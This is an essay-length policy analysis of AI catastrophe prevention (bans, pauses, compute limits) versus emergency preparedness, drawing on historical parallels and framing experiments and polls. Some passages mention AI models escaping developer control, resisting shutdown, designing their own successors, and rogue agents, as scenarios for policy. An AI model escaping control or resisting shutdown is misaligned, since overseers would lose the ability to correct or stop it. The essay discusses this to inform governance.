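Laboratories are a much closer parallel to AI than forests. Nobody decides that a bat will infect a pig, and such infections can start in millions of places, including farms, hunting grounds and market stalls. Sharma and colleagues conclude that officials can only sample these places. There are few enough laboratories to monitor them all, so the same researchers want compulsory safety standards, licences and incident reports for every one.

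To build a frontier model, a company hires specialists, buys many thousands of advanced chips, and runs them for weeks or months in data centres that need planning permission and a great deal of electricity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, so a government that wanted to stop the work could identify the companies involved.

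Prevention at the source is more feasible for AI than for natural pandemics, at least in principle. It could also be more complete, because governments can't stop viruses from circulating in animals, but a model can't escape or help a terrorist if nobody trains it.

Unlike viruses, though, AI developers have competitors, investors and lawyers to consider. Several company leaders say they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. The senator's office chose these remarks to support a bill, but they describe a real problem, which is that each company can sincerely prefer that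 everyone stop and still keep going as long as the others do.

Uncertainty about the danger makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position because nobody knows what level of AI ability would be catastrophic.

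Prevention also gets harder as training gets cheaper. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that better methods and hardware cut that number by two-thirds every year. After four years, it would take about 1,200 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building, and there would be many more companies to watch.

Once a developer publishes a trained model's files, known as open weights, nobody can control the source of the hazard, because nobody can recall the copies and some users may train the model further. A rule on open weights achieves almost nothing unless it applies before publication.

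### Proposals to ban, pause or cap development

The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise what it would do:

- ban the development and deployment of superintelligence permanently
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules
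- have the agency monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty"
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere

Under the bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems after the pause. Some current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI.

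Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The ban would target the process most likely to escape human control. If each model could design a better successor without help, officials might have only weeks to react to abilities that used to take years to develop. But AI already helps with much of AI research, so the law would have to specify how much help is allowed. A company could have one engineer approve every step and claim that people were still in charge.

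A lawsuit could halt frontier AI development without action by Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Those warnings may embarrass the companies in court, but a judge would still have to decide which models count as too advanced, which Congress has not settled.

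Other proposals limit computing power. The draft treaties from MIRI and others would require approval for training above a set size. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March 2026, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors can easily check whether somebody is building a data centre. But companies could continue training in their existing ones, for instance by switching chips from serving customers to training.

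### The case against stopping

Critics of the superintelligence ban start with its definition. The bill's summary defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a serious problem because the new agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so a broad reading of the bill could require companies to delete products that people use every day.

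Another objection is that a national ban would move the work abroad. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers could catch up, and the United States would have less influence over the result. Export controls on chips would slow Chinese developers but probably not stop them. The objection is much weaker against an agreement that binds both countries, which the bill also requires the government to seek.

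Stopping would also have serious drawbacks. Patients might wait longer for new medicines, and hospitals for better defences against hackers. Unless the pause also covered chips, researchers would keep improving them, and AI progress could jump when the pause ended.

Dobson and colleagues' pandemic formula helps explain why people disagree so strongly about whether this cost is worth paying. Suppose a pause costs $1 trillion and an AI catastrophe would do $1,000 trillion of damage (both figures are invented). The pause pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent only has to believe that the pause would remove a hundredth of it, but someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 will reject the pause however well it works, because even eliminating the risk would lower the probability by only 0.01 percentage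 points.

The bill's temporary pause and approval rules are easier to defend than its permanent ban. A regulator can raise a threshold that turns out to be too low and can approve useful systems, whereas Congress would have to pass a new law to correct a bad definition of superintelligence. Even a good approval system would not solve the problem of foreign competitors, so it would work best alongside an agreement with China.

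### When a warning is also prevention

Markotter and colleagues draw the line between prevention and response at the moment a pathogen enters a person. This line is hard to keep to, even for disease. Bernstein and colleagues object strongly to acting only after people fall ill, yet their prevention budget includes isolating and quarantining early cases.

AI has no equally clear moment when the hazard begins. OpenAI found that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold while still in development. If the hazard begins when a model gains a dangerous ability, OpenAI's safeguards were containment, like the locked doors of a laboratory that already holds a virus, but they were prevention if it begins when outsiders can use the model.

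A rule that halts training at a threshold both gives a warning and prevents the next step. The threshold must be low enough to allow for progress between tests if the rule is to stop the dangerous ability from arising. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 and gains up to 15 points between tests (invented figures). A developer that halts at 95 may see a score of 94 on one test and 109 on the next. To be safe, it would have to halt at 85 or below, which would stop some models that would never have become dangerous.

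A halting rule needs much of what a preparedness plan needs: reliable tests, inspectors who can see the results, and somebody with the authority to act at any hour. The main difference is that after an alarm, a halting rule requires the developer to stop training until it gets permission to resume, while a reporting law lets it send a report and continue.

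## Does planning for an AI disaster imply that it is inevitable?

A government could halt dangerous AI training and also write a plan in case the halt fails. The objection to doing both is that talk of coping with an AI disaster may weaken the will to prevent one.

### The argument in four steps

Put as an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. People who talk mainly about preparing for a disaster treat the disaster as given.
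2. Something that is given is nobody's choice.
3. If nobody chose it, the companies that build dangerous AI aren't responsible for it, and everyone else has to learn to cope.
4. Money and attention then go to coping, and less is left for stopping the disaster.

The argument mixes claims that need different evidence. Anyone can read the plans to examine whether the phrase "AI emergency preparedness" implies that an emergency will come. Finding out whether people who hear the phrase become more resigned takes experiments and polls. Whether prevention loses money can be checked in government accounts. A minister might say "when, not if" in every speech and still hire more inspectors, or avoid the phrase and cut them.

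### Who makes the objection about AI

The full argument is hard to find in writing about AI preparedness. Critics have mostly criticized related ideas, such as "resilience" or the inevitability of AI itself, so the four steps are a reconstruction.

The closest critic of such planning is probably David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal. When a survey asked how people could become more resilient as AI changed their lives, he replied in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that the questions assumed humans would still exist, and that other efforts at resilience would be meaningless if they didn't. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. In *AI is not inevitable*, the post that launched his campaign group Evitable, he rejects planning for a future in which only some people survive, perhaps "the ones with bunkers". He expects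 "it's inevitable" to become the only argument left against stopping AI.

Krueger's complaint about the survey is almost the reverse of the four steps, since the survey's questions took the AI for granted and left out the catastrophe. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* is also about the technology, and describes how mathematicians' speculations about self-improving machines acquired "the weight of prophecy" through repetition.

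Tauchnitz (2026), in *Resilience in the AI era takes two forms*, comes closer to the point about responsibility. She distinguishes the ability to cope with new conditions from the ability to judge and change them. She thinks a society needs both, but warns that people who cope well may put up with things they should refuse. Her examples are surveillance and automated decisions, not catastrophes.

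Some writers openly argue for moving the burden away from AI developers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they oppose "extraordinary" measures such as restricting what companies may release. One reason they give, quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, is that such measures limit people "who are not directly responsible for the harm". On this view, if a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital, the government should pursue the criminal and protect the hospital before it restricts the developer. Readers can reject this argument about responsibility because it is made openly. The objection to preparedness is that it could shift the burden in the same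 way without anybody arguing for it.

### Preparedness as a way of governing

The intellectual background comes largely from the social scientists Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff. *Vital Systems Security* (Collier and Lakoff, 2015) begins in the early twentieth century, when planners realised how much people had come to depend on linked systems such as electricity, water and transport. Their book *The Government of Emergency* follows officials in obscure American offices through the Depression, the Second World War and the Cold War, as they learned to see the country as a set of vital systems that could fail. The cause of a failure, such as a flood or a bomb, matters less to officials whose job is to keep those systems running.

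Lakoff adds in *Preparing for the Next Emergency* (2007) that governments turn to preparedness for risks that insurance can't handle. An insurer can price house fires because many happen every year. Nobody can price an AI catastrophe this way, but officials who disagree about the odds can still agree to buy backup generators.

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Lakoff wrote an essay for the US Social Science Research Council about what preparedness leaves out. Under President Carter, the new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had merged planning for natural disasters with planning for nuclear attack, because both required warnings, coordination and recovery. The planners also came to share an attitude that Lakoff sums up as "not a question of if, but when". Once officials ask only whether a city is prepared, they look at its evacuation plans and hospital capacity.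 The city's poverty rate and the number of people without health insurance no longer seem relevant, although poverty helped turn the hurricane into a catastrophe. Lakoff expected the failures in New Orleans to lead to more preparedness rather than a rethink of the approach.

An inquiry into an AI disaster could be just as narrow. Emergency planners would ask whether the hotline worked and how fast cloud companies closed the accounts, but they might never ask why a company had been free to train the model.

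*The myth of preparedness*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, makes the charge most fully. It examines British counter-terrorism drills for managers of shops, hotels and nightclubs. Police advisers open the sessions by calling the next attack "a question of when, not if", and a video then shows a bomb going off. Participants practise what to do in the first five minutes, the first fifteen and so on. The causes of the attack never come up, and in one imaginary news broadcast the blame falls on the buildings' architects.

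But a hotel manager can't do much about the causes of terrorism, and people in government work on stopping attacks, so a drill is poor evidence of a government's whole policy. The same video also tells its viewers that they can "help prevent" an attack.

Courtney Canter, an anthropologist, makes a similar claim about school shootings in Florida. She writes that preparedness "presumes the inevitability" of a bad future, whereas precaution aims to stop it. But after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland in 2018, Florida passed one law that did both. It made schools hold lockdown drills every month instead of once or twice a year, and it raised the minimum age for buying a gun from 18 to 21 and imposed a three-day wait. The drills don't seem to have convinced anyone that a shooting was coming. Pupils told Canter that they texted friends or fell asleep, and some teachers kept on teaching.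 Her interviews weren't designed to measure beliefs, but they suggest that people were more bored than fatalistic.

### Plans that reassure without working

One teacher showed Canter the sign marking the safest corner of his classroom, which was opposite a wall of windows. The teacher supposed the sign made somebody feel they had done their job. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" and says they have no chance of succeeding but serve as symbols of control.

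Clarke's best example is oil spill planning. Before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the industry claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* gives the plan's arithmetic for 4,000 barrels: 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000, another 1,000 would disperse, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore. That leaves 100 barrels, or 2.5 per cent. Clarke says no response on open water had ever recovered even 20 per cent. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water and applied them to a huge one.

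To take a hypothetical example, an AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that its methods for finding spam accounts would also find copies of an escaped model. Investors and regulators might then let it build a more dangerous model than they would otherwise accept. Clarke and Perrow found something similar at Shoreham, a nuclear power station that never entered commercial service. Organisations had used unrealistic plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others.

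This danger differs from fatalism, because someone who trusts a fantasy document believes the disaster would be manageable, not that it is inevitable. Prevention would suffer most if people believed both that an AI disaster will happen and that we can cope with it.

It is uncertain how much harm such plans do. In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) suspected that prevention suffers when staff believe in a plan, but thought Clarke had wavered on whether the plans make disasters more likely. Clarke also describes realistic plans that reduced the damage from real disasters. He blames the 2010 BP oil spill on a failure to plan realistically for the worst case, so his work supports testing plans rigorously rather than doing without them.

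### The quarrel over nuclear civil defence

In the early 1980s, American cities and hospitals refused to join emergency plans because they thought the plans made nuclear war more acceptable. Garcia reported in *The Civil Defense Solution*, a Harvard Crimson article, that FEMA wanted to be able to evacuate 145 million people from 450 likely targets before a Soviet attack. About 100,000 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, would have travelled 100 miles to Greenfield, a town of 20,000. The Reagan administration proposed spending $4.2 billion on civil defence over seven years.

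Cambridge's city council rejected the plan. It concluded that only nuclear disarmament could protect the city, and sent a booklet about nuclear weapons to 30,000 homes. A FEMA official replied that the alternative was to do nothing and "let people die needlessly". He pointed out that only 11 of 3,000 places had objected. But according to Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982), fewer than 400 of the more than 3,000 area plans had been approved.

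The Defense Department asked hospitals to set aside 50,000 beds for soldiers wounded in a future war abroad, and 433 hospitals had promised nearly 36,000 by the spring of 1982, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982). *The Hospital Response* (Coleman, 1982) describes several that refused. A hospital in Daly City, California, withdrew because such a war could turn nuclear, and it did not want "to deceive the public" about what doctors could do if it did. The head of a hospital in Napa objected to the growing acceptance of nuclear war as a "rational" possibility.

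The Pentagon answered that the beds were for a conventional war, though it admitted that such a war might escalate. The president of the American Hospital Association could not understand how refusing beds would deter anybody. A general compared soldiers to firefighters, who can't start planning on the day of the fire.

The doctors were right that no adequate medical preparation for nuclear war was possible, as the American College of Physicians' *Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* (1982) stated. But their refusal could have led to deaths in a conventional war, when the beds would have been useful. It is much less clear whether the plans made nuclear war more likely. Supporters of civil defence claimed that such plans made it less likely, and the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued that limiting casualties would help to deter an attack.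 Neither side could test its theory. The United States still had only a rudimentary civil defence system in 1984.

One reply to the inevitability objection is that a plan makes an abstract danger concrete and may strengthen the case for prevention. The quarrel offers some support for this, since Cambridge's councillors campaigned for disarmament because officials had shown them what an evacuation would involve. An AI drill in which ministers fail to contain an escaped model might have the same effect. But several of the councillors and doctors probably opposed nuclear weapons already, so a drill might not persuade people who had no opinion beforehand.

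### When climate adaptation was taboo

Environmentalists had a longer argument about adaptation, which means adjusting to a warmer climate, for instance by building sea walls. In 1992 Al Gore called adaptation a "kind of laziness". Legal Planet's *Why do we keep forgetting about adaptation* (2013) explains that people who wanted to cut emissions feared that talk of adapting was defeatist and would undermine their efforts. A 2006 Grist article discusses the complaint that the UN climate convention treated every dollar for adaptation as a dollar taken from cutting emissions.

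In February 2007, the political scientist Roger Pielke and three colleagues called in the journal Nature for an end to the taboo on adaptation. They wanted governments to treat adaptation as just as important as cutting emissions, according to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*. One reason was that emission cuts take decades to affect the climate, and storms were already killing people. Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, called the assumption that support for adaptation must reduce support for emission cuts "insidious". Grist's *The adaptation trap and the nonskeptical delayers like Roger Pielke* countered with a fair point, arguing that no meaningful adaptation was possible without deep cuts.

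Gore later changed his mind about adaptation. Global emissions had kept rising throughout the years when discussing it was taboo, so avoiding the subject had not been enough to bring them down. People on low-lying coasts may also have got less protection than they needed.

Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so some further warming was unavoidable whatever governments did. No AI catastrophe is unavoidable in this way. A better parallel to warming is the abilities of models that anyone can already download, because nobody can take those back. A company can still decide not to train a new model. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the word "adaptation" for avoiding harmful uses of AI, defending against them and repairing the damage. Its example is a system that automates convincing scam emails, which banks and their customers would have to adapt to.

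### Where the argument holds

Preparing for something doesn't normally imply that it will happen. Ferries carry lifeboats, and passengers don't conclude that the ship will sink. Most AI plans are worded carefully on this point. Wilkinson and colleagues, who see a crisis as perhaps the best chance for binding rules, ask governments to prepare for "the possibility" of one.

Others do use the word "inevitable". Mengesha writes of "inevitable failures", and Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, tells readers to assume "a future of inevitable normal AI accidents". Jackson means accidents that cost millions to billions of dollars, well short of a national catastrophe. A hurried official could easily misread this as a claim that catastrophes are inevitable.

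An accident may be inevitable only if people choose to build the system that causes it. Jackson takes the idea of inevitable accidents from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, however good the safety devices. Perrow concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power. If building a certain machine makes a disaster inevitable, that is a strong reason not to build it.

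Mengesha's figure of 99 per cent reliable prevention shows how much depends on such choices. Suppose that each dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious failure, and that the failures are independent (both simplifying assumptions). The chance of at least one failure among n models is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each AI model's safeguards are 99 per cent reliable and fail independently, the chance of at least one failure among 100 models is 63 per cent. That chance falls to about 10 per cent if companies train only ten models, or if the safeguards on all 100 become 99.9 per cent reliable. It is fair to call a failure inevitable only if the number of models keeps growing and the safeguards don't improve.

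The claim about responsibility is true of some proposals. Jackson wants strategy to focus less on how companies develop models and more on how people use them. But most of the reporting rules and emergency plans for AI put duties on developers, while school shooting drills put none on gun sellers.

So far, preparing for AI disasters seems to receive less investment than preventing them. Mengesha finds that existing work concentrates heavily on prevention, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that governments are reluctant to invest in resilience. Mengesha says that accepting some failures "does not weaken the case for prevention", but also argues that additional effort would now achieve more elsewhere. Both claims can be true. If a government spends $90 million on prevention and $10 million on response, the next $10 million might do the most good in response. But if officials repeated that reasoning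 every year without checking whether it still held, prevention would gradually lose its lead, and pandemic spending shows how lopsided the result can be.

Suppose the critics are right that a plan makes people a little less careful. It could still be worth having, depending on how much damage it prevents. Since expected harm is probability times damage, a plan reduces it as long as:

(1 + rise in probability) × (1 − cut in damage) < 1

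| Damage the plan prevents | Rise in probability that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% (the risk doubles) |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | about 5% |
| None | Any rise at all |

The objection is weak for an AI-assisted cyberattack, where backups and quick repairs might prevent half the damage. Planning would have to double the risk of an attack before it did more harm than good, so refusing to plan would be reckless. The objection is much stronger for human extinction, which Krueger has in mind, because a plan that starts after people have permanently lost control may prevent almost nothing. The doctors of 1982 faced the same problem with nuclear war. Even then, a plan does harm only if it makes people less careful, which nobody has shown for AI.

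### Wording and budgets that keep prevention in view

Officials can avoid much of the problem by naming the choices that lead to a disaster. These examples are invented:

| Instead of | A plan could say |
|---|---|
| "It is a question of when, not if." | "Criminals already use AI for fraud. Developers and governments can still prevent a permanent loss of control." |
| "Failures are inevitable." | "If companies train 100 models like this with today's safeguards, we expect at least one serious failure." |
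| "Society must become resilient." | "Developers must secure their models. Hospitals must be able to work for three days without their networks." |
| "This plan begins when a model escapes." | "This plan begins when a test suggests that a model could escape." |

The last change would also improve drills. The British exercises began with the explosion, when it was too late to prevent anything. An AI exercise could begin a month before the emergency, with a worrying test result and a company that wants to continue training. Ministers would have to decide whether to stop the training. If they let it continue in the morning, they would deal with the AI's escape in the afternoon and then explain their decision.

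Governments need a budget rule against moving money from prevention to emergency response without public scrutiny. Suppose an agency spends $60 million on testing and inspecting models and $40 million on emergency response, then decides after a frightening incident to open a $20 million crisis centre. If the money comes from testing and inspection, spending on prevention falls by a third. Parliament could require new money for the centre or a public vote on the transfer.

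A fixed ratio between prevention and response would be easier to announce, but an agency could meet almost any ratio by relabelling its staff, since Wasil and colleagues count prevention as part of "emergency preparedness". Pielke also warned in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* that tying adaptation money to emissions policy would leave adaptation poorly funded. It would be simpler to publish whether each item of spending makes a disaster less likely, less harmful or both.

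Governments could also charge developers for the plans. American nuclear operators already pay fees that support federal emergency planning around their plants. A similar fee for AI companies, rising with the danger of the models they train, would make those who create the risk bear part of the cost. Governments would still need safety rules, because a company that had paid for emergency planning might otherwise feel entitled to keep taking the same risks.

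## What experiments and polls show about the preparedness frame

No published experiment appears to have compared "prepare" and "prevent" messages about AI to see whether talk of preparing for a disaster weakens support for preventing one. None appears to have tested the effect of likening AI to a pandemic, either. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on climate change and crime, studies of other messages about AI, and polls.

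### What the missing experiment would need

Each participant would read one of five short articles, chosen at random, about the same danger, such as a model that escapes its developer's control:

- the danger alone
- the danger, and how governments could stop companies from building such a model
- the danger, and the government's emergency plans
- the same emergency plans, introduced with "a question of when, not if"
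- the danger, with both prevention and emergency plans

Half the readers of each article would also see a sentence comparing the danger to a pandemic. If "prepare" and "prevent" readers responded differently, researchers would need the first article to tell which message had influenced people.

Afterwards, participants would say how likely a catastrophe is, whether anyone can still prevent it, who would be responsible, and whether the government should halt dangerous training. They would also divide an imaginary budget between prevention and response. Because people often promise more than they do, they would also get the chance to send a real message to their representative. A second survey a month later would test whether any effect lasted.

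Any effect of a single article is likely to be small, so the study would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the approximate formula is:

people per article = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who support a halt and d is the smallest change worth detecting. If half of people support a halt, the numbers are:

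| Smallest change to detect | People per article | Total for five articles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 390 | about 2,000 |
| 5 percentage points | about 1,570 | about 7,900 |
| 3 percentage points | about 4,360 | about 21,800 |

An experiment the size of an ordinary opinion poll would therefore miss a drop much smaller than 10 points. With 7,900 people, researchers could also detect an overall effect of about 3 points from the pandemic sentence. They would need roughly four times as many people to find out whether that sentence changed the effect of the emergency plans by 5 points.

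### Adaptation and support for cutting emissions

Climate researchers have tested much the same worry. In *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) suggest that talk of adaptation might reduce support for cutting emissions by making climate change seem manageable, or that news of what adaptation costs might instead make people take the problem more seriously.

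In 2015, American researchers published two experiments on how learning about adaptation affects views on climate change. In the first, participants read a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to use water efficiently, to reduce emissions or to protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than the other moderates did, and were keener to subsidise the technology. A second experiment, about cutting the demand for air conditioning in public buildings, did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment gave any sign that learning about adaptation reduced concern about climate change or support for cutting emissions.

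An earlier study found that people who first answered questions about adapting to sea-level rise in their own area were more willing to cut their emissions, for instance by flying less. Perhaps the questions made climate change feel more relevant to their own lives.

A British experiment from 2014 comes closest to comparing "prepare" with "prevent". Its 800 participants read about either adapting to climate change or cutting emissions, with the action taken by either individuals or the government. On average, responses to the adaptation and emissions texts did not differ significantly on any of six measures, including support for policies to cut emissions. But people who had cared little about climate change beforehand supported these policies more after reading about adaptation than after reading about emissions. Those who already cared a lot tended to respond better to the emissions text.

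The researchers describe these differences as fairly weak. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an average effect smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation. It also had no group that read about climate change but not about any response to it, so it can't show whether either text changed people's views.

In a much larger experiment, researchers measured behavior after showing about 340,000 Facebook users messages about climate change. Some messages discussed reflecting sunlight away from the Earth or removing carbon dioxide from the air, two technologies that might lead people to stop worrying about emissions. In most cases, users who saw these messages were about as likely to support an environmental group as users who saw ordinary climate messages. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and extreme wording.

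Another team, however, found that learning about carbon removal can reduce support for policies to cut emissions. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) argue that stressing climate damage close to home may push people towards adaptation and away from essential emission cuts. Their argument is in tension with the sea-level study, in which closeness seemed to help. It matters for AI because an emergency drill makes damage feel close.

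The carbon removal and irrigation results may differ because removing carbon from the air seems to offer a way to undo emissions, whereas better irrigation only spares farmers some of the harm. If so, an AI emergency plan would be most likely to weaken prevention when it included a claim that officials could reliably recapture an escaped model.

The climate experiments suggest that reading one article is unlikely to cause a large backlash against AI prevention, though they don't rule out a small one. Most participants had also heard about climate change for years. Some warming is unavoidable, so building sea walls doesn't imply that governments have given up on prevention, but a plan for life after a permanent loss of human control might well imply that. The experiments also can't show the effect of years of official drills, because participants read for only ten minutes.

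### Crime as a virus or a beast

The comparison with disease might change which policies people prefer. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published experiments in which people read about rising crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast, and others that it was a virus. When asked what the city should do, about seven in ten of the beast readers suggested tougher law enforcement, compared with just over half of the virus readers. The virus readers were more interested in finding root causes and reforming society.

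This finding suggests that talk of disease leads people to look for the source, which would be encouraging for people who compare AI with pandemics. But the evidence for it is mixed. In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues reported four experiments that included a version with no metaphor and asked for people's preferences before and after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor, and reading about the crime wave pushed people towards enforcement whichever version they saw.

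Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor did make a difference. They argued that opinion on crime had shifted since the first study, so researchers needed to update the list of policies that participants chose from. The point is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if a different team had run the successful replication.

Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to AI policy. "Virus" in the Addison story is a single word that readers may hardly notice, while someone who proposes a WHO for AI makes the comparison openly, and readers can argue with it. Readers also remember COVID-19, which might make them think of lockdowns before root causes.

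### Fear, reassurance and willingness to act

Critics of extinction warnings argue that people who worry about the end of humanity will neglect the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe, but people stayed worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which they considered more pressing.

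The study is large and concerns AI, so it gives good reason to doubt that attention to one AI danger automatically reduces attention to another. But people can worry more without giving anything up, while inspectors and a crisis centre are funded from the same budget. The result is therefore weak evidence of how voters would divide that budget.

Reassuring people about AI may be riskier than frightening them. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation, and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. The participants didn't read an emergency plan, but an official who announces that the country is ready for an AI emergency is also offering reassurance and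 might get the same reaction.

The evidence on fatalism is less direct. A climate experiment with about 59,000 people in 63 countries suggests that frightening messages can increase easy actions without increasing demanding ones. Gloomy messages made participants more willing to share information on social media, but none of the 11 approaches tested persuaded more people to do a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several had the opposite effect.

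AI warnings also seem to move people less than campaigners hope. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which Menon and Zhang told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who expected it soonest were not significantly more alarmed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least in every demographic group. Threats to jobs and children mobilised them most.

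Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger outside their own experience, all of which are different from fatalism. A person who turns away from a message about extinction may have given up hope or may not believe the message, and a mobilisation score can't show which.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that disbelief is a large part of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women rated a pro-safety script as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did not convince conservatives. The second described the Hugging Face break-in instead, and catastrophic risk then seemed plausible.

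The company had no control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so it can't be sure how much the break-in contributed. But participants backed the proposed safeguards in both rounds, so a frightening real event did not make them give up. In the first round, they backed the safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The safeguards combined government tests and export controls on chips with incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. People seem to have seen no conflict between preventing a disaster and preparing for one.

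### What Americans tell pollsters

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Among Democrats the share was 76 per cent, and among Republicans it was 54 per cent (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent of adults thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The poll covered 2,140 adults and had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

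Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same majority in February, at 63 per cent. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did, leaving only 19 per cent who said "about right" and 2 per cent who said "too slowly". The polls were seven months apart, but the comparison suggests that people who want a slower pace are fairly sure of their view, while some of those who seem content may have no opinion.

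Polls about survival depend much more on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, asked about similar fears a few months apart:

| Source | What people were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
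| Jain, May–June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Jain, May–June | Their two most important issues | 6% named AI |

Someone can be concerned about a 5 per cent chance of extinction without thinking it likely, so the first two results are compatible. Company leaders and others also warned about rogue AI agents shortly before the Quinnipiac poll, which may have affected the responses.

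The last two rows come from the same 3,008 registered voters, 25 per cent of whom thought extinction likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. The poll can't establish whether this is fatalism, though it looks like it. They may have thought extinction was a long way off and had more urgent worries, such as rent. Some may have said "likely" without having thought much about it before being asked.

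People who expect AI to keep advancing still seem to want rules. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, found that people regarded the development of advanced AI as inevitable but still supported regulation and a pause. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three-quarters wanted strong regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, so other pollsters should repeat the questions. Neither poll asked whether people think an AI catastrophe is inevitable.

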